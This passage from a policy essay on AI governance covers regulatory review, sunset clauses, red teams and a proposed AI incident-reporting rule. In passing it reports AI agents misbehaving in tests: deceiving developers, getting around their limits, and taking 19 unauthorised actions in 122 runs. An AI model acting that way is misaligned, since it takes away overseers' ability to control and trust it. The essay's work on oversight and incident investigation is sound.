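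AISI was probably the public body with the most relevant skills. It had tested the same kind of model on the same kind of task and had caught agents misbehaving. But it sees models only when companies agree to show them, and it had no authority to enter OpenAI's offices or stop a test there. From August onwards, the EU was in almost the opposite position. It had the authority, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 of the office's more than 140 employees work on AI safety. Access could also be slow. The EU had asked for months to see Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

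A public body that wanted to investigate an incident without depending on the company would need money for computing as well as experts. METR had about 1,300 extremely long records to read, and gave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its partial study of one incident used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. That is 4 percent of the $10 million Congress gave the American institute for all of 2024.

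It would also need much more access than METR had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now thinks investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Amodei's proposed law would put outside evaluators inside the companies. A federal bill from July 2026, discussed in *Congress moves at tech pace*, would create a confidential channel for developers or members of the public to report incidents to the government. The bill would also override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and it does not protect employees who use the channel.

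## Whether institutions can be designed to change course

If governments reliably corrected their mistakes, Ball would have less to fear from early AI rules, and supporters of stronger powers could act sooner. Legislators can try to build correction into a law by committing the government to gather evidence and revise the rule, giving the rule an expiry date, letting an agency update its definitions, or holding a power in reserve until agreed evidence appears.

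### Promises to look again

From 1978 to 1993, four consecutive US presidents told federal agencies to review their existing rules. Only George H. W. Bush's 90-day review in 1992 produced a public account of what the agencies did, and even one of his party's senior advisers struggled to name specific changes.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had done better among 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment. Only five met the paper's criteria for planned adaptation, which were a prior commitment to re-examine the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence in time.

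Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence on how the rules had worked. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

| Programme that qualified | How new evidence reaches the rule | Weakness |
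|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Outside scientists check a new summary of the research, then the agency reconsiders the limit | Reviews run late, and some began only after lawsuits |
| Aircraft safety | An independent board investigates every civil air accident and recommends changes | The regulator can say no |
| Medicines | Doctors report side effects after approval | Busy doctors have little reason to report |
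| Human nutrition | A panel of scientists updates recommended intakes | Core funding ended in 1995 |
| Animal nutrition | Scientists update requirements species by species | Funding has declined |

The air quality programme is the best example of a government correcting a proxy. Its rule on airborne particles was first aimed at visible smoke, which officials measured by the total amount of suspended matter. Studies then showed that smaller particles were most strongly linked to illness, so the agency switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. The agency changed what it measured as well as the limit, which the officials controlling supercomputer exports failed to do for years. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

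Getting the particle standard right mattered because this one regularly revised rule may account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act produces about three-quarters of those benefits and that particle controls produce 90 percent of the Act's share (0.75 × 0.9), though such estimates are very uncertain.

In all five programmes, people outside the agency had imposed the system, and those who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. Congress added the air quality reviews as a last-minute detail of a 1977 law. It made the accident investigation board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations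 on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them.

Agencies have understandable reasons to dislike reviewing their rules. Punishing a company for breaking a rule that may soon disappear seems unfair, changing course looks weak, and re-examining an old rule uses money that could pay for a new one. But treating a rule as permanent also does harm that is easy to miss, because nobody has much reason to fund research on a question the government has closed.

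The survey by McCray and colleagues shows that planned adaptation is possible, but not that it usually produces better rules. It found the practice in five of 32 cases, but the search was informal and all 32 were already attempts at revision, so the practice is probably much rarer among rules in general. California's yearly review of its AI law separates studying the law from deciding whether to change it, but the legislature has not committed to acting on the advice, so the reviews could easily change nothing.

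### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US Constitution because it would force Congress to debate the army again and vote on it publicly. In the 1970s American states applied the idea to their regulators. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) reports that half the states passed such laws after 1976. The usual interval is four to twelve years, according to Baugus and Bose (2015), and legislative staff or state auditors normally carry out a review before the vote.

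Scholars disagree about whether these reviews achieved much. Gersen reports that the laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and their benefits doubtful. The judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought that states had abolished only trivial rules, which they would probably have repealed anyway. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews probably removed some low-value agencies, but that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass them and the process became routine.

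Other research is more favourable. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares all 50 states and finds that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes a study by Ryan Quandt, who works at the institute. The study found economic gains that depended heavily on the type of sunset. These results are compatible with Calabresi's complaint. A count of rules doesn't show whether a state dropped bad rules, useful ones or ones nobody was enforcing.

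In Israel, temporary laws rose from 3.5 percent of the laws passed by the first parliament to 15.4 percent of those passed by the nineteenth, according to Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist*. Most of the temporary laws did expire, contrary to the common belief that legislators renew everything. But Bar-Siman-Tov found reason to doubt that temporary laws lead to better regulation or to real experiments, so expiry dates seem more effective at ending laws than at getting anyone to learn from them.

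The US Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, but in 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act. Neither outcome shows whether legislators were responding to new evidence.

A sunset clause matters most when legislators can't agree, because it decides what happens if they do nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a rule is wrong by its expiry date, *H* the harm from keeping a wrong rule and *L* the loss from dropping a right one. If the legislature deadlocks, expiry is the better default when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, expiry is better when *p* is above 50 percent. If dropping a right rule is four times as bad as keeping a wrong one, *p* has to be above 80 percent. Gersen similarly concludes that temporary laws have the advantage where the first judgement is likely to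 be inaccurate.

Expiry dates may also affect which bills become law. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass, and suggest that the clauses influence whether lawmakers reach the necessary compromises. This would help anyone who wants an AI rule soon, but it would also make bad rules easier to pass.

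Expiry and review dates can be much closer for emergency powers, where a mistake can restrict everybody at once. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposes that regulations ministers bring into force before Parliament approves them should normally expire within two months. It also recommends a full reassessment of the national emergency strategy at least every three years. Britain's influenza strategy went unrevised for far longer than three years, but McCray and colleagues' six unconfirmed review cycles suggest that writing down an interval is not enough to ensure that reviews happen.

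### What a review has to ask

After the swine flu programme, Ahart (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*, gave a congressional committee the General Accounting Office's main recommendation on how the government should decide about such programmes. The office wanted the health department to "establish key points at which the program should be formally reevaluated" when the scientific evidence is very limited.

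Sencer objected that officials had already done this by reconsidering the programme in June, July and December 1976. *Reflections* concedes that he had a point. The June and July reviews failed because nobody had written down the plan's assumptions. Neustadt and Fineberg list more than a dozen, including that one dose per person would be enough, that Congress would not need to pass a liability law, and that storing the vaccine would be useless. By July the first two were in serious doubt. A published list, headed by Alexander's question about when to switch to storing the vaccine, would have given President Ford something specific to reconsider.

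The people who wrote a list of assumptions may not be the best ones to test it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), Hallett identifies three mistaken beliefs that had spread among officials: that Britain was well prepared, that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic, and that there was no need to study beforehand how well restrictions would work. She wants governments to use red teams, groups from outside the civil service that look for flaws in a plan. Outsiders haven't absorbed the institution's habits of thought, and they risk less by asking awkward questions. She recommends mixing specialists with people who think critically but don't know the subject.

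Jeremy Hunt's part in Exercise Cygnus shows how a non-expert can help. Officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. He refused, and officials then developed new procedures for making such decisions.

The evidence for red teams is mostly of this kind, though many witnesses also approved of them. Outsiders can make the same mistake. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second in the world overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic, which probably made ministers more confident. Red teams were also not a new idea when the influenza strategy came out in 2011. The Ministry of Defence had published guidance on them by 2010, and Neustadt and Fineberg had warned in 1978 about "group think" on flu panels and recommended that other scientists check the panels' logic. Christopher Whitty thought it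 would be unhelpful to make ministers choose between competing scientific views during an emergency. Hallett's answer is that planning is the time to hear those views, which seems right, but a red team still depends on a minister willing to act on its findings.

### Definitions that an agency can update

Correcting a definition in a law or treaty can take years. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so it was not legally in orbit. In 1979 the two countries agreed on wording that covered such missiles.

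An agency can move faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with slightly modified chips that complied with the rule. A year later the department extended the rule to those chips and waived the usual 30-day wait, so the change took effect within a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of any future redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses this case to show that agencies will sometimes update a rule quickly. Normally, though, an agency has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first, and companies can challenge it in court if it skips these steps too freely.

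The usual failure is that officials keep adjusting a number after what it measures has stopped mattering. Winter and Bullock recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that officials and judges can check the number against it. They admit that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality.

Flexibility also makes companies nervous. Early versions of SB 1047, California's AI bill, would have let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think the drafters probably added the fixed cost threshold to assure startups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. DeepSeek soon made that threshold obsolete.

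### Powers that wait for a trigger

Winter and Bullock also suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, such as, in 1976, a second outbreak of swine flu. Legislatures can then debate a power while things are calm, and companies know in advance what would trigger it.

Hardly any evidence exists on how such triggers perform. The closest working example is the American accident board. McCray and colleagues count it as planned adaptation even though it has no review schedule, because its staff and money are ready in advance and an accident triggers an investigation. Nobody can overlook an airliner crash, and an unnecessary investigation wastes little.

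Triggers for AI are harder to write. California's incident-reporting requirement is a kind of trigger, but someone must first decide whether a model deceived its developer and increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer that expects a test result to bring restrictions may also avoid running the test. And a trigger still depends on assumptions about what the threat will be. A plan triggered by a second outbreak of swine flu would not take effect for a coronavirus, and one triggered by a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen would not have taken effect after the attack on Hugging Face.

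Triggers are easiest to defend when anyone can observe them and the action they start imposes little burden, such as an investigation. Halting a model's training requires stronger evidence, which may arrive late.

### What flexibility costs

A company that spends $30 million to comply with a rule pays an average of $3 million a year if the rule lasts ten years, but $10 million a year if it ends after three. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may therefore prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. They also suspect that consumer and environmental groups fear repeated reviews, because companies can afford to contest the same issue each time.

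Gersen points out that legislators may gain more from a series of short-term deals than from one permanent law, since interested groups have to keep coming back to them. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes state sunset reviews as mainly a way for legislatures to control agencies, with better government as a possible side effect.

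Officials could also use their discretion to gut the rule. An agency that can raise an outdated compute threshold can raise it until no company has to comply. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians to supervise the agency, but that gives little protection when the politicians themselves want the rule gone.

### A reporting rule for AI

The table sets out an invented rule that combines these devices. It starts from the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden.

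| Part | What the law would provide | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn officials early about dangerous abilities or behaviour in advanced AI, including models still under test | A number that outlives its purpose |
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the agency may change the number or replace the measure | Cheaper training, distillation and reasoning |
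| What they report | Safety test results every three months; within three days, any case in which a model got around its developer's limits | Having to prove serious danger before reporting it |
| Review | In the third year, by an outside body with its own budget | An agency judging its own work |
| Named observation | A report that told officials something important they did not know and led someone to act | A review with no definite question |
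| Expiry | After four years; the named observation extends the rule for another four, and otherwise the legislature must vote to keep it | Automatic renewal |

Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the irregular activity it detected among its agents in May 2026, whether or not anyone had been harmed. A report that led OpenAI or the government to stop the tests would also have extended the rule.

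But the three-day duty might produce too many reports. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tests would have nearly 1,600 actions to report. The agency would need the power to let companies group routine cases together, and it would have to use it carefully because a serious case might look routine at first.

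Deciding when to end the rule is harder than deciding when to extend it. If important reports arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance of seeing none before the three-year review is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. A quiet period would therefore be weak evidence that the rule was useless, so the legislature gets a vote before the rule expires.

The reviewers should also test some models below the threshold, since dangerous ones would not appear in the reports. A small random sample would not tell them much. If three of 400 unreported models were dangerous and the reviewers tested 40, they would miss all three about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). They would do better to choose models that were trained to copy a leading model's answers or that performed surprisingly well for their size.

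To make the rule harder to weaken, the law could require the agency to complete the normal public process before exempting companies, but let it add companies immediately. An addition would lapse after six months unless the agency completed the same process. This bias towards coverage is reasonable because an unnecessary report is a small burden on a company. It would be much harder to justify for Amodei's speed limit, where covering a company by mistake could delay its work for months.
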